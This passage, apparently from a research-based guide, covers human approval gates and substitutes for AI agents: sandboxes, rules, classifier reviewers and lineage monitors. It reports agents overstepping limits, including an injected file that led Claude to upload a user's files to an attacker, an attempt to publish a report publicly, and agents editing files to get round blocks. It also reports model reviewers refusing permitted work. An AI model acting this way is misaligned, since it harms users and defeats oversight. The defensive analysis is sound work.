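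Many products are looser than this. Wang and colleagues find that the most common way to reduce prompts is an "always allow" button, and that each click permanently widens what the agent may do. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval for an operating-system command can last for a whole project, but CodeBuddy can ask again if, for example, a command approved for downloading documentation later also writes an unexpected file. In *Sema Code*, a main agent passes its permissions to the agents it starts, so a user's approval can extend to agents she has never seen.

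### Six design choices

Wang and colleagues break the design of runtime approval into six dimensions. The last column here applies each one to the refund agent.

| Dimension | Options in existing systems | A sensible choice for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what the person approves | A command, a batch of actions, a plan, a set of file changes or a wider permission | One call to `issue_refund` |
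| Granularity: how far one approval reaches | One command, one tool, a whole plan or a whole session | That call only |
| Trigger: what makes the agent pause | Every action, leaving a sandbox, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule or low confidence | A large sum, or an unusual number of refunds to one customer |
| Response options: what the person can answer | Yes or no, "always allow", an edit or written feedback | Approve, refuse or correct the amount |
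| Fatigue mitigation: how the system limits requests | Remembered approvals, sandboxes, risk screening or plan approval | One daily review of the small refunds |
| Information: what the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison or a summary with details on demand | The refund, the order and the customer's message on one screen |

Object and granularity sound alike, but the difference matters. With "always allow", the person looks at one command and consents to many.

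The paper also reports that the most informative displays accompany the rarest kinds of approval. File edits come with before-and-after comparisons, and plans come with outlines. For the most common request, to run a single command, the user often sees only a line of code or a question such as "Allow this action?", which gives someone who isn't a programmer little basis for an answer.

### When is a gate worth its cost?

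Long before today's agents, Horvitz (1999) studied when software should interrupt someone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. If it asked and she didn't reply, it withdrew without acting.

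Horvitz chose between the three by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If g is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

expected utility of acting = g × (value of acting if she wants it) + (1 − g) × (value of acting if she doesn't)

The same formula, with different values, applies to asking and to doing nothing. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that acting is worth 1 if she wants the service and 0 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.9 if she wants it and 0.8 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. These invented values produce the two thresholds Horvitz describes. The software should do nothing if g is below 17%, act if it is above 89%, and ask in between. If she is busy and both values of asking fall by 0.1, the software should ask only when g is between 33% and 78%.

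Researchers still build on this approach. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls work of this kind the sharpest early statement of when a system should take the initiative. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth option, assisting, and subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions, wrong actions and lost privacy.

Approving an agent's actions differs from LookOut's problem in two ways. The user of LookOut knew whether she wanted a meeting, so her answer settled the matter, whereas someone reviewing a refund can be wrong. And LookOut's mistakes were cheap, since the worst result was usually an unwanted calendar window. A rule for approval gates therefore has to include the reviewer's errors and the size of the loss. A gate pays for itself when:

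p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and L the loss it would cause. The cost of a review is c, the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action is f, and the value of that action is V. The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the value lost, on average, by blocking good actions.

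Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the refund agent's refunds are wrong and each wrong refund loses the full amount. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong refunds, never refuses a good one, and costs $0.50 per review. Reviewing a $40 refund then saves an average of $0.48 (0.02 × 0.6 × $40), which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a $2,000 refund saves an average of $24, so human approval is easily worth requiring for a refund of that size.

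With these inputs, the break-even point is $0.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $42. The retailer could let the agent pay smaller refunds by itself and send larger ones to an employee. But the threshold is sensitive to the guesses behind it. If the reviewer catches only 30% of wrong refunds, it doubles to about $83. If she still catches 60% but also refuses 2% of good refunds, and each refusal costs the retailer $50 in lost goodwill, it rises to about $123. The easiest input to overestimate is probably d, the share of wrong refunds the reviewer catches, since most people assume that a reviewer will notice an obvious error.

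The amount shouldn't be the only trigger either, because error rates vary widely between groups of customers. If 10% of refunds are wrong among customers making their third claim in a month, reviewing a $40 refund to one of them saves $2.40 on average, nearly five times the cost of the review. This is a financial reason to use IMDA's trigger for atypical behaviour.

### Losses that are hard to price

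Some losses are hard to price, such as the harm to a customer whose home address the agent reveals to a stranger. The retailer can still use the rule by calculating how large the harm would have to be to justify checking replies. If 2% of replies contained such an error and the other inputs stayed the same, checking would be worthwhile if each disclosure did more than $42 of harm. The harm is clearly greater than that, even without an exact figure. If only one reply in 100,000 had the error, the harm would have to exceed about $83,000, and whether it does is much harder to judge. L should also include losses to customers, or the retailer will review too little whenever someone else bears the cost of a mistake.

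Fixed rules are better than averages when a single error could ruin the company. A 1-in-100,000 chance of deleting every customer record may count for little in the formula, but the business may not survive if it happens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has agents escalate an action if it is irreversible, if it exceeds a spending limit or if the estimated chance of success is too low. Any one of these is enough, so an agent must escalate an irreversible action even when it is within the spending limit. *Proactive Service Agents* likewise rules out any action on outside systems when the agent's authority is unknown, although the agent may still ask for permission. It also recommends either fixing the weight of each kind of cost in advance or reporting the costs separately, which makes it harder to adjust the weights later to justify a decision.

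### Small actions that add up

A rule that tests each action separately can miss the total. Fifty $40 refunds come to $2,000, but none would trigger a review on its own. Reviewing them one by one would cost $25 and save $24. If an employee instead checked the whole list at the end of the day, the review would cost $5 and would still save $8 even if she caught only 20% of the errors. The payments would have to wait until she had checked them.

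The retailer could also require approval once the day's refunds pass a set total. If hidden text led the agent to split one large payment into many small ones, this limit would catch it. The limit would also reduce the damage from errors with a common cause. If the agent misreads a new returns policy, most of the day's refunds may be wrong, and catching one early could prevent the rest.

Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are both routine, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is a data leak. A gate on `send_reply` should therefore depend on what the agent has already read and who will receive the message.

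## Do people notice a bad action when asked to approve it?

An approval gate is only worth having if the reviewer catches enough wrong actions. The 60% catch rate in the refund example was a guess. Researchers have started to measure the real rate, and their results range from about 5% to 76%. The highest result comes from an experiment in which half of all requests were bad, so participants met bad requests far more often than most employees would.

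### What users of a coding agent do

The most detailed data on everyday use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions.

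Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but the two trends could have more mundane explanations. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt it until they turn off the approval prompts. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it technical context it lacked, and in another 17% the agent was slow,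 stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many harmful actions users stopped or how many they missed.

Watching agents also gets harder as they work for longer. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, a long time to watch for a rare mistake. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

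Programmers can watch their agents less closely than a retailer can, because they can test finished code before anyone uses it, which isn't possible with a payment. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for many Claude Code users. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggested that manual review can become a habit. Forkast, a news site, puts the figure at about 93%, based on other Claude Code data.

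Either number sounds like carelessness, but Anthropic also notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer should approve those. With the symbols from the rule for approval gates, where p is the share of actions that are wrong, d the chance of catching a wrong one and f the chance of refusing a good one:

approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

A user's approval rate alone doesn't show how well she spots bad requests. If 3% of requests are bad and she refuses all of those and nothing else, she approves 97%. She also approves about 97% if 0.5% are bad and she refuses a tenth of those, along with 3% of the good ones.

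The same problem undermines a comparison by Hyrax, a software blog, which reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but people also reject sound plans because they prefer a different approach, and they rarely have such preferences about a command that lists files.

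To measure d, someone has to know in advance which requests are bad. Anthropic ran a test of this kind, and Hyrax reports that people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The newsletter writer mvidmar traces the overall figure to Anthropic's announcement, which describes the reviewers as paid testers.

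The fall from 17% to 5% is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because it is based only on commands that the testers should have refused. But Anthropic published the result while arguing for its own automated alternative, and paid testers may take less care than people protecting their own files. Still, if the retailer's reviewer caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the break-even point for reviewing a refund would rise from about $42 to $184, and at 5% it would rise to $500.

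### What the reviewer sees

People caught a much higher share of bad actions in experiments with other designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and made 12 decisions, six of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time per decision |
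|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Many of the bad actions looked harmless on their own. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file built from the full invoice records. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the more general point that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives too late.

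Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for bad actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the rearranged screen than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The rearrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, as people approved 7 out of 30 with either screen.

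With the better screens, reviewers took about twice as long as they did with the short description, and they refused more good actions. If 2% of 1,000 requests were bad and the rates stayed the same, the best screen would stop about 15 of the 20 bad actions, compared with 9 for the short description, but reviewers would also refuse about 139 good actions instead of 81. For a $40 refund, those extra refusals could easily cost more than catching the extra errors would save, but they would be well worth accepting for an action that could expose every customer's records.

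The rates would probably change, however. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main danger when bad requests are rare. That could partly explain why their volunteers did so much better than Anthropic's testers, although the tasks and the people also differed.

### Speed, effort and false confidence

Microsoft researchers had less success helping people check an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

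One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those six cases noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

The researchers then compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between types of summary, which may explain some of the gap. How the agent's process looked may also have contributed, because participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. This is another reason to show reviewers the shop's records instead of the agent's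 account.

In the final study, the researchers used a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence for each. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with this display, down from 271 with the ordinary one. But the published results imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, entirely because people rejected fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

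These numbers are rough because there were so few participants, and a better display might work. But a company that judged the new display by how quickly and confidently people used it would have considered it a clear success.

Reviewers' confidence and the number of tests they run are poor measures of how well they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

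Involving people earlier doesn't reliably solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, which found that taking part in an agent's planning did not lead users to trust the agent appropriately.

### Do warnings help?

In *Are You Sure?*, the largest of these experiments, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings make people more alert. They gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to complete with an agent set up to mislead them. Each person did three tasks, then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

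When people saw only a fixed notice about risks, 8.6% reported anything unusual. This rose to 20% with a reminder that stayed on the screen and 25% with an alert that interrupted the task. Fewer could explain what had gone wrong: 2.7% with the fixed notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

Alerts helped most when the answer was easy to check. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% on a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% on an email task, which took more careful reading. But people who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing stronger warnings, partly because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

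Li and colleagues didn't ask anyone to approve a specific action, so their detection rates may be lower than a reviewer would achieve at an approval gate. These rates are more relevant to human-on-the-loop oversight, where a person has to notice without being prompted that something is wrong.

Before the tasks, about 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but confidence made no measurable difference. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of problems and the less confident noticed 8.9%. Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are more vulnerable than other people because they trust the agent's process, but the evidence for this is thin. With the fixed notice, 69 technical professionals noticed 6.8% of problems and 114 other people noticed 9.6%, a gap that could easily be chance. Still, the technical professionals in this sample did no better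 than the others, so the retailer shouldn't assume that its IT staff will make the best reviewers.

### What older research adds

People were bad at answering computer prompts long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, *Android permissions*, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. They also cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent requests more or less automatically when the requests looked like familiar boilerplate.

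Much of this also applies to agents. A user who wants to finish a task sees a request that looks like dozens of earlier, harmless ones, and approving it is the quickest way to continue. Automation bias makes this worse, because each correct action gives the reviewer a reason to check the next one less carefully. A teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment had believed that AI output needed double or triple checking, but decided afterwards that "this was just fine".

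We can't use the older studies to estimate how often people will catch an agent's bad actions, though. Android permission screens asked for general access before the user had seen the app do anything, whereas an agent can ask about one specific payment, which the user can compare with an order. That should make the decision easier, provided the screen shows both. But the reason to refuse may be something that happened several steps earlier, and the user has chosen to delegate the work. Li and colleagues suggest that delegating makes users ask whether something is done instead of whether it is safe.

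A large field study from 2013, also cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that the effect of browser security warnings depends strongly on their design. The results for the four approval screens fit that finding. Wang and colleagues claim that users click through more than 90% of one type of browser security warning without reading it, but the research doesn't show that people ignore every warning.

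### When oversight becomes an excuse

If people catch so few bad actions, requiring human approval could do more harm than not requiring it. A company might know that its agent makes serious mistakes but deploy it anyway, because an employee approves each action. Her approval makes the system look acceptable to customers and regulators, although she can't do the checking that the rule requires. When a bad action gets through, the company can blame her for approving it.

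*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent, so users risk becoming "liability sponges". The institute says effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious.

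*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewing an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, and concludes that people need to be more closely involved while the agent runs. But that could mean more approval prompts, and Anthropic's testers got worse as they saw more of them.

The criticism is strongest when nobody has checked whether the reviewers can notice a bad action. Many organisations could check, because oversight can be tested much like any other part of a system.

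### Testing the reviewers

The retailer could train its reviewers on past mistakes. It could then add fake bad refunds to their normal queue, record how many they refuse, and change the screen or the workload if they approve too many. The harness must block these test refunds even when a reviewer approves them, so that the test can't send real money.

The test requests should be rare, or reviewers will become more alert than usual. Suppose reviewers handle 200 requests a day and one in 100 is a test. After 20 working days, they will have seen 40 tests. If they refused 24, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 75%. One week of tests would be too few to show whether a new screen had helped.

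The tests also need to cover different kinds of mistake. A $400 refund on a $40 order is easy to spot, but a reply that quotes the wrong customer's address may not be. If all the test requests contained obvious mistakes, a high catch rate wouldn't show whether reviewers notice the harder ones. The retailer should compare results from the start and end of a shift, since a reviewer with a good average could still miss almost everything when tired. It should also count how many good refunds reviewers refuse, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

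The retailer would learn much more from this than from the overrule rate that IMDA recommends tracking. A low rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers aren't checking carefully. The retailer can distinguish between the two by seeing whether reviewers reject requests it already knows are bad.

Training needs to be tested in the same way. Li and colleagues found that, in the groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of the people who noticed a problem said they would be more cautious in future. They propose practice sessions with simulated attacks, which seems sensible, but they didn't measure whether participants caught more problems afterwards. People's confidence had little to do with their performance, so their promises to be careful are weak evidence that they would catch more.

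Tests only measure how well reviewers catch the mistakes that someone thought to include, so reviewers who do well may still miss a new kind of attack. Testing also answers the criticism of oversight only if the organisation acts on the results. If reviewers still catch only 5% of bad requests after training and a redesign, the retailer can no longer count their approval as a safeguard, or fairly blame them for what they miss. It would have to cap what the agent can pay out, or take the refund tool away.

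## How can approval requests be made fewer without losing protection?

Anthropic's testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as they answered more approval prompts, so removing needless prompts could help reviewers judge the rest. An organisation can confine the agent to a sandbox, write standing rules, let another model judge each action, or ask a person only when the agent's steps together would have a forbidden result. It can also make actions easier to undo, so fewer need approval. Each of these methods lets through some harmful actions that a careful reviewer would have stopped.

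### Sandboxes

In 2025, Claude Code asked its users before almost every command or file change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that replaces most of these prompts. The user decides in advance which folders the agent can change and which internet domains it can reach. The agent works freely inside those limits, and the user sees a prompt only when the agent tries to cross them.

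The operating system enforces the limits on the agent's commands and on any program those commands start. By default, the agent can change files only in the project folder. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and asks the user about new ones. Each limit depends on the other, because an agent with open network access could send the user's login keys to a stranger, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

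Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, so someone who used to answer 50 prompts would answer eight. The company didn't explain how it measured this. The figure covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or let through.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also starts with network access turned off and usually can't touch anything outside the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

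A sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside its limits. For example, the agent can still delete an afternoon's work from the project folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, reduces this risk by letting users share a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletions.

Data can also leave through an approved domain. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Cowork that an outsider reported. Cowork's sandbox had to let the agent reach Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's credential for those servers. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of approved domains. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only the session's own credential. The company also now treats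 approving a domain as giving permission to use everything that domain offers.

### Standing rules

Sandboxes suit agents that run code, but the refund agent can do damage through the tools it is supposed to use, so the retailer needs rules about how it uses them. For example, the harness could deny any refund to a card other than the original, ask an employee to approve refunds above a set amount, and allow the rest. These rules have to check the arguments as well as the tool's name, because a rule that allowed every call to `issue_refund` would allow a $400 payment to a stranger's card.

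Programmers often write rules that allow far more than they intend. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read credentials or send data over the internet. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python.

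Users also widen access by clicking "don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, that choice is permanent for a command in a given project folder, but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow such permissions later. An expiry date would help, because a programmer rarely needs the same access a month later.

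A rule that describes what is harmless is safer than one that lists dangerous words to block, though it still has to be written carefully. Database queries that begin with `SELECT` normally only read data, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that such a query can call a function that changes something.

The order in which the software checks its rules also matters. Suppose a team allows all `git` commands but wants a prompt before `git push`. Claude Code checks "ask" rules before "allow" rules, so the prompt appears. Docker's *Permissions* describes agent software that checks "allow" first, so under the same rules the agent would push the code without a prompt. A team that kept its rules when moving from Claude Code to that software could lose the safeguard.

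### A second model that judges each action

Rules can't tell whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. Claude Code's auto mode gives that decision to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier:

- Tools that only read, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow, run immediately.
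- Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve something, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

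When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more missed cases in return for fewer needless blocks.

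Suppose 10,000 of an agent's actions reach the classifier and 50 of them (0.5%) are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, auto mode would stop about 41 or 42 of the harmful actions and miss eight or nine. It would also block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly half of its blocks would be mistakes. If only 0.1% of actions were harmful, it would miss about two of the ten harmful actions and still block about 40 harmless ones. Needless blocks do little harm, because the agent normally finds another way without interrupting anyone. Misses do more harm, and their number grows in proportion to the share of actions that are harmful.

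The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The examples also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it tasks with a clear goal but unclear limits, such as how much to delete. It let through 81% of the harmful actions, partly because the classifier never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a clean-up job was unavailable, agents often edited files to get the same effect. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

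Ji and colleagues chose these tasks because they were ambiguous, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. If that rate did apply, about 40 of the 50 harmful actions in the example would get through. Anthropic's analysis of its classifier's misses also suggests that ambiguity is the main weakness. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

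Auto mode still outperformed the paid testers in Anthropic's August study, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands they faced, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so a second check by equally inattentive people would have added little. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker because people who choose different modes may also do different work, and because a model graded the harm.

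OpenAI uses a second model in a narrower role. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews, in place of the user, Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this agent, which approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. Like human approval rates, this figure doesn't measure how many bad requests the reviewer catches. OpenAI also warns that broad standing rules can remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

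The choice of reviewer model can matter a great deal. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether model reviewers respect users' permissions. A small Qwen model approved 258 of 436 forbidden requests, while a version three times its size approved only one. A third reviewer approved 11 but refused 168 of 745 permitted requests, which would stop a lot of ordinary work. For this reason, *SteerBench-Work* (2026) includes scenarios in which the correct decision is to let the agent proceed, and these make up 56 of its 106 scenarios.

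### Judging the combined effect

All of these methods can fail when harm comes from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. In the invoice example from their study of approval screens, hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who should get only summary totals. A person who approves each step separately has no reason to refuse, because the evidence of a problem is in an earlier step.

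The researchers built a monitor to find such cases. The harness gives it a record of every tool call, with the actual arguments and effects, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account. The monitor keeps track of files, recipients and permissions, and of the data that went into each file, which is called its lineage. When the agent creates a new file, the file inherits the lineage of everything the agent used to make it:

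lineage of new file ⊇ lineage of input 1 ∪ lineage of input 2 ∪ …

So `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoices whatever the agent calls it. A legitimate file of totals comes from those invoices too, so the monitor must also consider how the agent made each file. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

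Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 24 pairs of scenarios that they had not used to develop it. Each pair had an attack and a harmless version. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, ran each version five times with the monitor blocking violations and unknowns, and five times with every request approved.

| Agent | Monitor | Attack runs with a forbidden effect | Harmless tasks completed |
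|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor prevented almost 90% of the forbidden effects, but each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks with it. In a separate test on 120 forbidden requests, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless requests.

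The system's record of earlier steps improved detection the most. With the full record, the system caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on a combination of steps. It caught 48 without lineage and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When it did not compare actions with the user's own restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

The researchers suggest letting the monitor decide the clear cases and sending the unknowns to a person. In the separate test, the person would have answered only eight of the 240 requests. But nobody has tried this with real reviewers, and the seven missed violations would have gone through without anyone seeing them.

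The results also depend on complete records. When the researchers removed some of the logs, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 combined violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Many companies use outside services that don't report everything they do, so their results may be closer to these. The monitor caught 60 violations when attacks were designed to evade it. The scenarios were scripted, and the two agents were much weaker than the models many businesses now use.

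The retailer could use a monitor like this to stop only those replies that contain another customer's address.

### Making actions reversible

An organisation can also skip an approval if it can reliably undo the action. The agent can save replies as drafts, so that an employee checks twenty at once instead of answering twenty prompts. The harness can also delay sending for ten minutes, but this helps only if a person or program checks the reply in that time.

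Changes to files and databases need a backup. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work at the same time, divides each tool into three parts. The first saves what is needed to undo a change, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. For example, the tool copies a database's structure and contents before deleting it. Other systems reverse a whole task. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails.

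Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's account must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, illustrated here with examples from the online retailer.

| Class | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
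| No effect | Looking up an order | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private note that the harness has saved | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ordering a replacement that the shop can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open customer records | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

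Few actions belong in the "restorable" class. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools, of which 203 change something. They marked 115 of those as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. Even 31 may be too high, because when Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he rated 67 tools as riskier than their labels and only six as safer.

Reversibility also barely reduced approval requests in their test. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and counted the requests each policy would have produced. A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have produced 1,895, and their own policy 1,904. Adding backups removed one request, because few of the recorded actions were file edits that a backup could restore. Coding agents might benefit more, since much of their work consists of such edits.

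Undoing a change can cause new damage if someone has worked on the file since. In the same study, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight trials. A merge tool kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to choose between them when they were on the same line.

Backups cannot undo a sent email, a completed payment or the disclosure of a secret. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, therefore recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

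### How the substitutes compare

| Method | Interruptions | Harm it misses | Reliance on a model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 84% fewer prompts, by Anthropic's count | Damage inside permitted folders, leaks through permitted domains | None |
| Standing rules | None for actions they allow | Anything that a broad rule permits | None |
| Second model | About 200 times fewer stops in Codex, by OpenAI's count | 11–17% in two of Anthropic's tests, 81% in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | Heavy |
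| Monitoring combined effects | 8 of 240 requests, if people decide only the unknowns | 7 of 120 violations, and more when records are incomplete | None during checks, but someone must state the restriction precisely |
| Reversible execution | One fewer request out of 1,904 in a replay | Anything that people outside have already seen or acted on | None, if people classify the actions correctly |

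The figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which method works best. Sandboxes and narrow rules work the same way even when the agent misreads its task, so it makes sense to start with them. A second model can then judge the remaining actions. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

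## How is an agent's access to tools and accounts limited?

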